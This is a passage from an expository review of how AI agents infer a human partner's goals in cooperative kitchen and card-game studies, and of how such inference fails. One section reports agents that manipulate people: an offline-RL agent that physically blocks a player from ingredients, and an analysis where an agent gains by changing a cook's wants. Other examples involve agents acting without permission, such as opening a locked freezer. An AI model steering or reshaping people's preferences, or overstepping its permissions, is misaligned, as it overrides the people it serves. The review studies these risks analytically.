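Proxies can also be too passive. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that imitation agents for Overcooked stay in one place most of the time, and suggests that they learned to stand still because the recorded players had too little time to react between steps. A test with a motionless partner favours an agent that does all the work itself, which is the kind of agent a test of understanding should catch.

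Some proxies are trained on few recordings. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of Cross-Environment Co-Play, trained each test proxy on five recorded games, or three for the Forced Coordination layout, though they also tested with people. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) had 28 to 31 recorded games for each of its new kitchens. Yu and colleagues plotted the behaviour of imitation programs and people in three layouts and found that the programs didn't show all the behaviour that people did.

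The main problem for testing intent is that everyone in these recordings was trying to make soup for points. A program that imitates them can't have a different goal, such as leaving a row of onions on the counter. It also can't change goals or report afterwards whether the agent seemed to understand. Such a proxy is good enough for finding out whether an agent gets stuck behind a slow or clumsy cook, but tests of hidden goals need people or artificial partners with hidden goals.

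### What Hanabi players preferred

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked people directly. In Hanabi, players build five piles of cards together for a maximum of 25 points. Each hint about a partner's cards uses one of a limited supply of tokens, so players try to work out why their partner chose that hint.

The researchers compared SmartBot with an agent that had learned through other-play. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote, and a later study describes it as using common human conventions. Both agents play well with copies of themselves, with SmartBot averaging 23.0 points and the other-play agent 24.1. In an earlier test with people, the other-play agent had averaged 15.8. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that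 pairs of people average 17 on one online Hanabi site.

After a practice game, 29 adults played three games with one agent and three with the other. They didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers varied the order. After each game, they rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" and "The agent does not understand my intentions" on a seven-point scale. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

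Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and rated it as the better Hanabi player. Mental workload was the only rating that did not differ, and some participants said that the other-play agent took little effort because they had given up on cooperating with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

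Doing well with the other-play agent didn't make people like it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with it, and all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the other-play agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

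A study of 29 people could miss a moderate difference in score, especially since the researchers didn't give both agents the same decks. The difference in preference is much clearer. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a follow-up with 241 people, also found that the final score was a worse predictor of people's preferences than measures such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other artificial agents.

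People's reports don't directly measure understanding either. SmartBot interprets hints by fixed rules, so an experienced player may feel understood because the rules match her habits, even though SmartBot has inferred nothing about her in particular. If she played unusually, it might misread her. A test of whether an agent understood its partner's intent therefore needs both the partner's report and a record of what the agent did.

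### A test procedure for intent

The following procedure combines these lessons. It is set in the kitchen, but it would work for any task where a person can have several goals.

1. Hide the goal. Draw it at random for each game and tell only the person. The list should include goals that the usual scoring ignores, such as leaving a row of onions on the counter.
2. Score the result by that goal, whatever the game normally rewards.
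3. Test three versions of the agent with the same people and kitchens. The tested version has to infer the goal. The told version receives it at the start. The ignoring version keeps its initial probabilities for the goals, whatever the person does. The three should be identical in every other way, including how well they cook.
4. Record when the agent identifies the right goal, how often its help is wrong or duplicates the person's work, and what the person reports.
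5. In some games, have the person switch to a different goal partway through.

The told and ignoring versions show how much there was to gain from understanding the person. If *S* is the average score of each version, the share of this gain that the tested agent achieves is

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{tested}} - S_{\text{ignoring}}}{S_{\text{told}} - S_{\text{ignoring}}}$$

Suppose two agents, one skilled and one clumsy, get the following scores (all invented).

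| Agent and partner | Ignoring | Tested | Told | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled agent | 120 | 124 | 200 | 5% |
| Clumsy agent | 40 | 65 | 70 | 83% |
| Clumsy agent, partner changes her mind | 40 | 46 | 66 | 23% |

The skilled agent has a much higher joint score, 124 to 65. Knowing the goal would have raised its score by 80 points, but watching its partner raised it by only 4. The clumsy agent gained 25 of a possible 30 points by watching, so it needs better cooking skills, while the skilled agent needs a better way of inferring goals. The last row shows that the clumsy agent works out the goal at the start of a game but mostly misses a later change, which can't be seen in the second row.

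The share means little when the told and ignoring versions score almost the same. If they scored 190 and 186, ordinary variation between games could move the share anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the tester should choose a kitchen where the goal matters more. Even the told version has to work out the person's next action and current subtask, so a high share shows that the agent inferred the goal, not that it coordinated well in other ways.

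To record how early the agent identifies the goal, the tester needs to know when this first became possible. Suppose the cook spends ten steps washing her hands and fetching a pot, which she would do for either soup, and then turns towards the onions. An agent that settles on onion soup at step 13 has taken three steps to identify the goal. An agent that settled on it at step 4 was guessing, and would be wrong in the games where she wanted tomato soup. If the agent reports probabilities, the tester can record the first step after which its probability for the right goal stays above, say, 80%. For other agents, the tester can record when the agent first takes an action that helps with only one of the goals.

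Testers should count wrong help and duplicated help separately. Fetching tomatoes for an onion soup suggests that the agent has mistaken the goal, while fetching a second plate for the same soup suggests that it hasn't recognized which subtask its partner is doing. If the agent reports its estimates, testers can also count unhelpful actions that follow a correct estimate, as Goel and colleagues did.

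The person should answer questions after each game, before seeing the score. Siu and colleagues' two statements about intentions are a good start, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers questionnaires on perceived cooperation and teaming, checked with data from 409 people. Asking her which goal she thought the agent was working towards also helps. If she names the wrong goal in a game where the agent had the right one, its actions weren't legible enough.

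When partners change their minds, the tester should measure how many steps the agent takes to follow, and also how often it abandons the right goal in games where the partner's goal stayed the same. An agent that gives up on onion soup every time the cook steps away from the onions will notice every real change quickly, but it will also switch to tomatoes when she was only reaching for a cloth.

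## Where inference from joint activity goes wrong

An agent can do inverse planning correctly and still misunderstand the cook. The calculation depends on assumptions the designer made before the cook acted: that her real goal is among those the agent considers, that her mistakes are random, and that the agent didn't cause the behaviour it is watching. An agent that acts on the result also assumes that she will accept the means it chooses. Any of these assumptions can be wrong while the agent's confidence stays high.

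### A goal that isn't on the list

A cook walks towards the onion crate to throw out some onions that have gone off. The agent watching her considers only two possible goals, onion soup and tomato soup. After two steps, it assigns a 98% probability to onion soup, as in the original soup calculation with β = 1.

Suppose the designer had added "discard" with a prior of 0.10, leaving 0.45 for each soup. A cook walks to the crate the same way whether she wants to cook the onions or bin them, so her two steps count heavily against tomato soup but don't distinguish onion soup from discarding. The odds of onion soup over discarding stay at 4.5 to 1, as in the prior, until she does something more likely under one goal than the other. In the table, she then carries the onions towards the bin, and each step towards it has probability 0.88 if she is discarding them and 0.12 if she is making either soup.

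| What the cook has done | Two soups listed: onion soup | Discard also listed: onion soup | Discard also listed: discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the onions | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Then one step towards the bin | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Then a second step towards the bin | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The longer list changes what the agent should do even before she turns to the bin. With the payoffs from the kitchen errands, the agent should fetch onions without asking only if the probability of onion soup is above 0.875 (assuming that unwanted onions waste 4 of her steps here too). With the shorter list, the agent puts that probability at 0.98 and brings more onions to someone who is trying to get rid of them, whereas the longer list lowers it to 0.81, so the agent asks first.

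The sign of a missing goal is that every listed goal predicts the person badly, as with a partner who matches no type in the library. Three steps towards the bin would have a probability of only 0.002 under either soup, although the posterior for onion soup would not change. This sign appears late, because "onion soup" predicted her steps as well as her actual goal did while she was walking to the crate.

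Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, criticise goal-inference methods for needing the full set of possible goals in advance, along with past actions labelled with the right goal, which takes a lot of labelling or constant feedback from users. Listing many more goals doesn't fully solve the problem because, as they point out, the probabilities can then take so long to settle that no time is left to help.

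A general-purpose model can propose possible goals when a robot has no list of them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot cook that does this. The person states a loose preference, such as "sweet", and a language model keeps updating a set of dishes that fit both the preference and the actions so far. In 967 simulated sessions, with recipes that averaged about 23 steps, the robot made 4.90 mistaken steps per session without a list, compared with 1.92 when the same method had a list of all 30 possible recipes. When the robot without a list could also ask questions, it asked about two per session and made 4.10 mistakes, or 3.12 with a larger language model.

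A version that ignored the stated preference and only watched the person made 11.75 mistakes without a list of recipes. It also planned differently, so the missing preference may not explain the whole difference. Every hidden goal in these tests was an ordinary dish, such as a smoothie or a stew. The results show that a language model can partly replace a list of recipes, but they provide little evidence about a cook whose goal isn't a recipe.

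Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, applied the idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model proposes goals over and over, and the program groups the proposals that mean the same thing. It stops when its estimate of coverage, the chance that one more proposal would repeat an earlier one, reaches 0.95:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\text{goals proposed exactly once}}{\text{all proposals}}$$

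This drops any goal that came up only once. If 19 of 20 proposals were the two soups and one was "throw out the spoiled onions", coverage would be exactly 0.95, and the program would stop and discard the right answer. The estimate measures how thoroughly the program has sampled the goals the language model generates, but the cook may have a goal that the model rarely generates.

Fu and colleagues therefore added a check for missing goals. If the person pushes the joystick away from the direction needed for each proposed goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes the failed goals into account when it proposes new ones. Twelve people used the system. They finished tasks about as quickly and as often as when they steered the arm alone, but spent less time steering, and 11 of them preferred it to the alternatives. One participant complained that a rival method, which commits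 to a single guess, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

The check suits joystick control because the person is constantly correcting the robot. But a cook working at her own counter may go several minutes without doing anything that contradicts a wrong guess.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

The rationality parameter β allows only for random mistakes, which cancel out if the agent watches for long enough. If a person's mistakes are systematic, watching longer makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

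When a person acts on a false belief, an agent that doesn't allow for it makes systematic mistakes about what she wants. Suppose someone swapped the onion and tomato crates overnight. The cook wants onions and walks to where they were yesterday, where the tomatoes are now. After two steps, an agent that assumes she knows about the swap is 98% sure she wants tomato soup. If the agent gave even odds to her not having noticed, it would put each soup at 50% after the same two steps. The mistake becomes clear when she looks into the crate, stops and turns round. An agent can guard against this by keeping a separate estimate of what the person believes, as the MindClaw system does, but it then has to watch her for longer before it can be sure what she wants.

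Short-sightedness causes similar trouble. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person in a grid with one reward nearby and another farther away. If she is short-sighted, she sees only the near reward and takes it. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the near reward must be worth almost as much to her as the far one, although she never considered the far one. The paper compared robots that had the correct model of a person's irrationality with robots that always assumed noisy rationality. Whether the robot had the correct model mattered far more than which kind of irrationality the person had. Some kinds even made a person's preferences easier to infer when the robot had the correct model.

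The agent can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a cook uses dried basil because the fresh basil has run out, an agent that doesn't know this may infer that she prefers dried. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), some errors of this kind do much less harm than others. In the worst case, the person's choice is the one that fits her true preferences least among the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

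Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved that tiny biases in behaviour can be constructed that make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. But they also proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

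The soup formula gives a feel for how both can be true. Suppose the two crates are equally close and the cook picks onions with probability *f*. With β = 1, the number of extra steps she would walk to get onions rather than tomatoes is

$$v = \ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

If *f* is 0.99, the agent infers that onions are worth 4.6 extra steps to her. If a habit that the agent doesn't know about raises *f* to 0.9999, the estimate doubles to 9.2 steps, though her behaviour has changed by only about one percentage point. The estimate grows without limit as *f* approaches 1. Near the middle of the range, the same error hardly matters, since going from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the estimate by 0.04 of a step. So an agent should be careful about inferring very strong preferences from things a person does almost without exception, because she may just do them out of habit.

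A proportional bound also limits only the worst case, so a better model of the person lowers the maximum error but can still increase the actual error. In Milli and Dragan's example, one model predicted people better but inferred their goals worse. They also found that a robot can mistake ordinary work for teaching, which is another case of a wrong model of the person.

### Whether behaviour can separate values from irrationality

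Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can fix the model, even if the observer already knows the person's whole policy π.

They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. *R* is her reward, meaning what she values. *p* is her planner, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if

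$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer wants to recover *R*, but any reward fits the observed behavior when paired with some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, since the planner can ignore the reward and always output π. The following three planner-reward pairs fit any cook's behavior perfectly.

| What she values | How she plans | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Produces her actual behaviour whatever she values | She has no preferences and acts this way regardless |
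| Doing exactly what she does at each moment | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She is perfectly rational and never makes a mistake |
| Not doing what she does at each moment | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She is perfectly irrational and always does what she least wants |

These pairs are absurd, but there is a less obvious one. For any sensible pair, reversing both the values and the planner gives the same behaviour. The soup formula has this property too. It depends on the costs only through the product $\beta Q$, and changing the sign of both leaves the product alone:

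$$(-\beta)\,(-Q_g(s,a)) = \beta\, Q_g(s,a)$$

A cook with β = 1 who wants onion soup takes the same steps, with the same probabilities, as a cook with β = −1 who wants to avoid it, so an observer couldn't tell which cook they were watching, however long they watched.

If the agent picks the wrong pair, it can fall far short of the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the agent does, there is some reward it can't rule out under which this shortfall, called regret, is at least half the largest possible.

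Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by applying Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The three absurd pairs are simple by this measure, because a few short operations can build each of them from the behaviour itself. The reversed pair takes barely more code than the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that the pair people would find reasonable needs a longer program, because it has to record every bias and how strong it is. For example, an irrelevant number (the last digits of a person's social security number) can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

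The conjecture is the weak point, because a reasonable account of a person can be long without being longer than the shortest program for her behaviour. If her behaviour comes from wants and biases, describing those might be the shortest way to produce it. The argument may also wrongly imply that physicists can't find useful laws, since someone could "explain" physics by saying that the universe began empty and that the only law is "this exact history happens". Physicists have found useful laws despite this.

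A physicist who could predict every experiment, including those nobody runs, would have achieved most of what physics aims to do, but an assistant that could predict the cook perfectly would still have to decide which parts of her behaviour to support and which to compensate for. If she leaves out the salt, for example, it has to decide whether to add some or to conclude that she likes soup without it. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, the reversed pair would be almost as simple.

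A small assumption is enough to rule out the reversed pair. Every formula for inverse planning in a kitchen includes it by requiring β to be positive, which means that people are more likely to do what brings them closer to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption and argue that the designer has to supply it because no observation can. They are fairly hopeful about finding good ones, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational and so must already share such assumptions.

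Their poker example shows how much the inference depends on shared assumptions. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably has worse cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and his confident manner has persuaded her that he will win. In this hand the two goals are opposites, and both explain the call. Most of us would settle the question by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that works only because we assume she will then act roughly in line with her goal.

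A kitchen assistant can make this error even when all its predictions are right. Checking whether the cook undoes the agent's help is a good test, but it relies on another normative assumption, that people undo what they don't want. More data won't expose a bad assumption of this kind, so developers should write these assumptions down and check them with the people who will use the agent.

### When the agent causes the behaviour it observes

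An agent can steer its partner by changing what is easy to reach. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to do this in Overcooked to help people who were playing inefficiently.

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed set of recorded games. The agent can combine parts of different games into a strategy that appears in none of them. In one recorded game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby and picks it up. From games like these, the agent can learn that leaving a plate beside someone may get them to serve the soup.

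For the first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded pairs of people in 20 games of 1,200 timesteps under ordinary rules. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters, without the other knowing. The researchers then doubled the value of soups delivered by the human in Asymmetric Advantages, and of soups containing only tomatoes in Forced Coordination. Ten people played with the agents, for a total of 30 games of 400 timesteps per kitchen and method. The offline agent earned more than agents that imitated the recordings and one trained by fictitious co-play. In one game, it left a plate near the person and went to collect ingredients. The person then dropped their onion and plated the soup.

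The second experiment aimed to change the person's strategy lastingly. In two more kitchens, all-tomato soup was again worth double, and the agent estimated the person's current strategy from the last four states of the game. It learned to stand between the person and the onions while the person was heading for them, and to return to its own work when the person turned to the tomatoes. This agent earned more with people than the alternatives did, including an agent that had the same history but did not estimate strategy separately.

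Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that always fetches onions and can't be influenced. With this partner, all the agents scored about the same, which suggests that the advantage with people came from how people responded. The rewards rose between the first and last 100 timesteps of a game. That fits with the agents influencing people, but the players may just have been getting better at the game.

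The study measured reward and didn't test whether an agent would mistake the new behaviour for the person's own wish, but an agent plausibly could. Careful inverse planning gives the right answer while the agent is blocking the onion crate, because the state includes the agent's position and a cook who wanted onions would also turn away. However, Hong and colleagues suggest that someone who has been blocked repeatedly may keep avoiding an ingredient even when the way is clear. Nothing in the current state then explains why the cook walks past the onions, so after two steps the agent is 98% sure that she wants tomato soup. This can happen even if the agent counts only her actions as evidence, and not its own, because its blocking has already changed how she acts.

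Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same loop in advertising. A system shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it. They also show that an agent could have a reason to bring this about. Let *ε* be the probability it gives to the idea that whatever the person wants after being influenced is what she truly wants. The agent compares serving her original wants with changing her, which is worth

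$$\varepsilon\, V_{\text{new}} + (1 - \varepsilon)\, V_{\text{old}}$$

where $V_{\text{new}}$ is how well the outcome would satisfy the new wants and $V_{\text{old}}$ is how well it would satisfy the original ones. Say that leaving the cook alone satisfies her original wants to a value of 10 (all these numbers are invented). The agent could instead get her to care about nothing but a tidy counter, which is easy to provide and would be worth 100 by her new standards and 6 by her old ones. If *ε* is only 0.05, changing her is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, so the agent does better by changing her.

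Judging every outcome by what she wanted beforehand removes this incentive, but not all of them. If she is bad at getting what she wants, an agent that takes over her decisions will score better even by her original standards. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism doesn't yet include anything like self-determination.

A milder version of the loop appears whenever an agent keeps learning from a home it has already altered. Patel and Chernova simulated three households in which robots put objects where they expected the user to want them. Every five days, the robots retrained on records that included their own moves. Two earlier methods had done well on fixed recordings, with F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a robot covers many of the user's moves and makes few wrong ones.) With a simulated user who could accept, undo or redirect each move,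 the scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002. Under the second method, the user took 1.6 extra actions for every action they would have taken alone.

That last figure depends a lot on the simulated user, which was a language model. With a simpler scripted user who didn't react to the robot, the same method saved 20% of the user's actions. Real people might have switched the robot off early. Still, scores dropped sharply with both simulated users, so fixed recordings are a poor guide to how these robots would perform in a home. Patel and Chernova also tried leaving rejected moves out of the training data. This made the results worse, perhaps because the robot then trained on a tidier home than the one it had to work in.

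A designer should suspect this error when a preference appears only after the agent starts helping, or when it shifts towards whatever the agent makes easiest. The best protection is a record of how the person works without the agent. If the cook reaches for onions on evenings when the agent isn't helping, the agent probably influenced the choice of tomatoes.

### Wanting the end without allowing the means

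Suppose the agent has avoided all these errors and knows for certain that the cook wants onion soup. Good stock is in a locked freezer, and the key hangs on a hook. The cook has opened the freezer several times this week. May the agent open it too?

The agent can infer from her behaviour that the freezer contains stock and that she finds it worth the trouble. It can't infer whether anyone else may open the freezer, because she would open it just as often either way. If the agent is 70% sure that she wouldn't mind someone else opening it, it is still 70% sure after watching her open it fifty times.

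Even an agent that is certain about the soup can be too unsure of her permission to open the freezer. Suppose using the frozen stock saves her 4 steps and using a stock cube from the shelf saves 3, but opening the freezer is as bad for her as 20 extra steps if she minds. If the agent is 70% sure of her permission, the freezer is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2 steps on average. It beats the stock cube only if the agent is more than 96% sure. An agent that has a list of soups but no estimate of permission ignores the 20-step loss, compares 4 steps with 3, and opens the freezer.

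In one of Ghose and colleagues' trials with a real robot arm, the robot inferred the right goal but took an unwanted step. The participant asked for "something healthy" and started on a vegetable salad. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and when they said the bowl, it correctly began helping with a salad. It then poured oil into the bowl, which the participant marked as a mistake. In another trial, the robot started blending a smoothie while the participant still wanted it to fetch ingredients. Nobody had forbidden the oil, so these are errors about the recipe rather than breaches of a rule. They show that knowing the dish leaves a lot undecided about how to make it, though there were only three trials, all with members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project.

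A person and Hong and colleagues' blocking agent may both want a high score, but that doesn't mean the person agrees to be blocked to get it. Hong and colleagues warn that influence can do harm when the agent is wrong about what people value, but a person could reasonably object to being influenced even when the agent is right.

The usual ways of scoring assistants tend to hide this problem. In Patel and Chernova's simulation, a move counts as effort saved if the user would otherwise have made it. Their formal definition of cost can account for what a person enjoys doing, but the tests give every action the same cost. If a cook wanted onion soup and liked chopping the onions herself, the score would go up each time the agent chopped them for her, even though she would lose something she enjoys.

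When a person undoes a step that does serve her goal, the agent has done something she didn't permit. If she puts the stock back in the freezer and carries on making onion soup, the agent had the right goal but used the wrong means. It should keep its estimate of the goal and lower its estimate of what it may do. Patel and Chernova's robot does something similar. For each object and destination, it separately estimates how often the user builds on a placement instead of reversing it, and it holds off for a while after a rejection. With the reactive simulated user, it saved 17.7% of the user's actions, compared with 2.1% for the better of the two earlier methods.

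Learning from rejection works for a cereal bowl on the wrong counter, where the first mistake does almost no harm, but it is a bad way to find out about the freezer. Fu and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the robot's share of control low. Even when the robot is confident of the goal, its movements get a weight of only 0.1 against the person's 0.9, and only the person can open or close the gripper. Similarly, the kitchen agent could do freely whatever the cook can easily reverse, and treat everything else as off limits until she shows that it isn't. She can do that without speaking, by taking the key off the hook and handing it to the agent.

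## Joint activity compared with stated instructions

The cook can give the agent permission to open the freezer by handing it the key or by saying "use the frozen stock". Most people working with an agent can both act and talk, so a designer needs to know how much each adds. A few experiments have measured this by giving the same observer a person's actions, words, or both.

### Actions alone, words alone and both

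Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made this comparison in two simulated settings. The first is the puzzle with four coloured gems behind locked doors. Each door opens only with a key of its own colour, and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. The second is a household simulator with jobs such as laying the table. Across the 30 puzzles and 25 household problems, the human usually takes some actions and gives an instruction, and the assistant must then infer the goal and help.

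The full program uses the instruction as one more factor in its inverse planning. The researchers also tested one version without the instruction and another without the actions. In the table, "steps" is the length of the finished plan relative to the full program's.

| Evidence | Puzzle: probability of true goal | Puzzle: steps | Household: probability of true goal | Household: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
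| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Both | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

With four gems, a blind guess would give the true one a probability of 0.25, so actions alone revealed very little in the puzzle. In the household problems, the assistant identified the goal better from words than from actions, but it helped about equally well with either. This is possible because some help, like fetching a plate, suits several goals.

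Actions and words work well together when they give information about different parts of the goal. Suppose an agent is helping a cook who could be making onion soup, tomato soup, an onion tart or a tomato tart, all equally likely at first. A step towards the onions makes the agent 88% sure of onions but doesn't distinguish soup from tart, so the probability of onion soup is 0.44. If "can you pass the ladle?" makes the agent 88% sure of soup, the request alone also puts onion soup at 0.44. Together, the step and the request raise the probability to 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. In one of the household problems, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives". The request names the cutlery, and the plates show how many of each to bring.

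An assistant can also waste an instruction by taking it too literally. In one puzzle, the human asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the gem. The full program fetched both, while an assistant that only carried out the request did not. In the household problems, the literal assistant's plans were 1.48 times as long as the full program's. It seems to have done worse than the actions-only version, which received no instructions.

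These figures don't show whether words or actions are more informative in general, because the researchers wrote the problems and deliberately varied how much each revealed. In the puzzle, they allowed the human only one instruction because more would have made the goal trivial to infer, although a real person could say "I want the yellow gem". The test also limited what actions could reveal, since the assistant stopped updating its probabilities once it had the instruction and learned nothing from the human's later actions.

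Ying and colleagues show that an instruction adds less information as people see more of the actions. Before anyone in the scenes had moved, people who had read the instruction gave the true gem an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for people who hadn't. By the middle of the scene the figures were 0.56 and 0.44. By the end, when the actions had revealed nearly everything, they were 0.94 and 0.92.

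An assistant would take longer to infer the goal than these observers did, because they also saw a robot already helping with the right gem. In one scene, people without the instruction caught up only when the robot unlocked the blue door, as the human had asked. An assistant that doesn't yet know the goal can't learn it from its own actions.

### When telling works better than showing

In those studies the human was mainly trying to reach a goal. People who set out to teach can choose their examples carefully, but words still have an advantage when the lesson is complicated. *Show or Tell? Exploring When (and Why) Teaching with Language Outperforms Demonstration* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) had people teach each other concepts in real-time games, either in words or by demonstration. The first experiment, with 416 people, varied the complexity of the concepts, and people taught the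 complex ones better in words. In a second experiment, hiding features such as shape and colour from the teachers badly hurt teaching in words but not teaching by demonstration. This suggests that teachers use words to state a rule in terms of such features, whereas a demonstration gives examples from which the learner has to work out the rule.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found the same pattern among artificial agents. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks, but language became the better method as tasks got harder. Language also lost less of its effectiveness when the teacher was less competent, perhaps because a poor teacher's mistakes become part of the demonstration.

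Explaining a task demands more of the teacher than demonstrating it, though. An earlier paper, also called *Show or Tell?*, points out that a teacher who demonstrates only has to do the task well and leaves the learner to infer why she did it that way, while one who explains has to work out what the learner doesn't know. Many of the teachers in that study told their partner straight away about the most valuable objects, "pink circles", but mentioned that triangles were worthless only later or not at all. Similarly, a cook might say which onions are best but forget to mention that the sprouted ones should be thrown away.

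### What actions express poorly

Prohibitions take a long time to learn by watching. Suppose a new cook thinks there is a 50% chance that his colleague has a rule against using the good knife. If she would otherwise use it for one chopping job in ten, he must watch her leave it alone for 28 jobs before he is 95% sure of the rule, although she could tell him "don't use that knife" in two seconds.

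Conditions are even harder to learn through joint activity. Suppose a cook finishes the soup with cream except when a certain regular is at table four. One evening, the new cook working with her notices that she has left it out. He can think of 16 facts about that evening that might explain this, including the day of the week and the guest at table four. Suppose each of the 15 wrong explanations also holds on half the evenings when she does add cream. Every evening with cream then lets him rule out about half of the wrong explanations that remain, so after four, about one wrong explanation is left besides the right one.

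If her rule depends on two of those facts at once, he has 120 possible pairs to consider. An evening with cream rules out only the pairs in which both facts hold, so he needs about 20 evenings before only one wrong pair remains. If she states the rule instead, "no cream for table four on Fridays" is only two words longer than the simpler rule.

Absent objects are also hard to refer to through action. According to *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching*, someone demonstrating a task actually performs the actions involved, so the cook can't demonstrate how much saffron to add when there is none. She could hold up the empty jar, but the new cook might think she wants more saffron, a substitute, or a clean jar.

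A partner cannot tell which distant outcome someone intends while her actions still fit several plans. A cook making a double batch to freeze half for Sunday does the same things she would do for a large party tonight until she gets out the freezer boxes. By then her partner may have set the table for twelve. An instruction at the start is most useful in these cases, as it was for the observers in Ying and colleagues' study.

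Actions also don't show the reason behind them. The cook changes her chopping board before she slices bread, and her partner can copy her without knowing why. He should change the knife too if a guest has a nut allergy, but he could just dry the board if it was only wet. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* reports a study by Clegg and Legare in which children watched someone perform a task with unnecessary steps. They copied those steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". The action was the same kind either way, so the words changed what the children thought it was for.

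### What actions express well

People remember a sequence of steps better when they have seen it. In *Exploring the effects of demonstration and enactment in facilitating recall of instructions*, participants recalled 62% of the steps on average after a demonstration and 48% after spoken instructions. *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents* reviews similar results with silent video in adults and children. These studies tested recall of the steps, so they don't show that anyone understood what the steps were for.

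Actions are also more precise than ordinary words about anything that comes in degrees. When orders pile up and the cook works faster, her partner can match her pace, but he couldn't tell from "hurry up" how fast to work. If she leaves one slice of onion on his board, he can see how thin she wants the rest. Actions can convey style in general this way, including how neatly to wipe the rim of a bowl.

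Joint activity also conveys location well. A cook can put one bowl down to show her partner exactly where she wants the others, and neither of them needs a name for that part of the counter. Clark's TV-stand builders also showed location this way, using a screwdriver.

Partners can also divide up work without discussing it. If one cook starts on the onions and leaves the carrots, her partner can take the carrots. If she falls behind, he can see her pile growing and take some onions too. If they had agreed on the split in words at the start, they would have to talk again to change it. In all these cases, both can see what she is conveying, and he finds out within seconds if he has misread it.

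### Instructions leave things out too

An instruction rarely covers everything a person wants. Ghose and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "I want oatmeal for breakfast", which leaves open whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare, and what order to do things in. The robot can ask about each detail, or the person can spell them all out, but either way the person has more work to do.

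Users sometimes can't spell out every requirement because they don't know them all. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a user whose online checkout keeps timing out. He asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, with only the confirmation lost, so an agent that does exactly what he asked will charge his customers twice.

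Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project but needed the user for the rest.

They then built 64 software and research tasks to test whether agents find such requirements. Each task has five requirements, and the agent can discover all of them from the code, the records or its own experiments. The first instruction states at most two, and in 39% of the tasks it states none. When eight leading models received the full list, they met all five in 61% to 83% of tasks. With only the first instruction, their success rates dropped by 53 to 67 percentage points.

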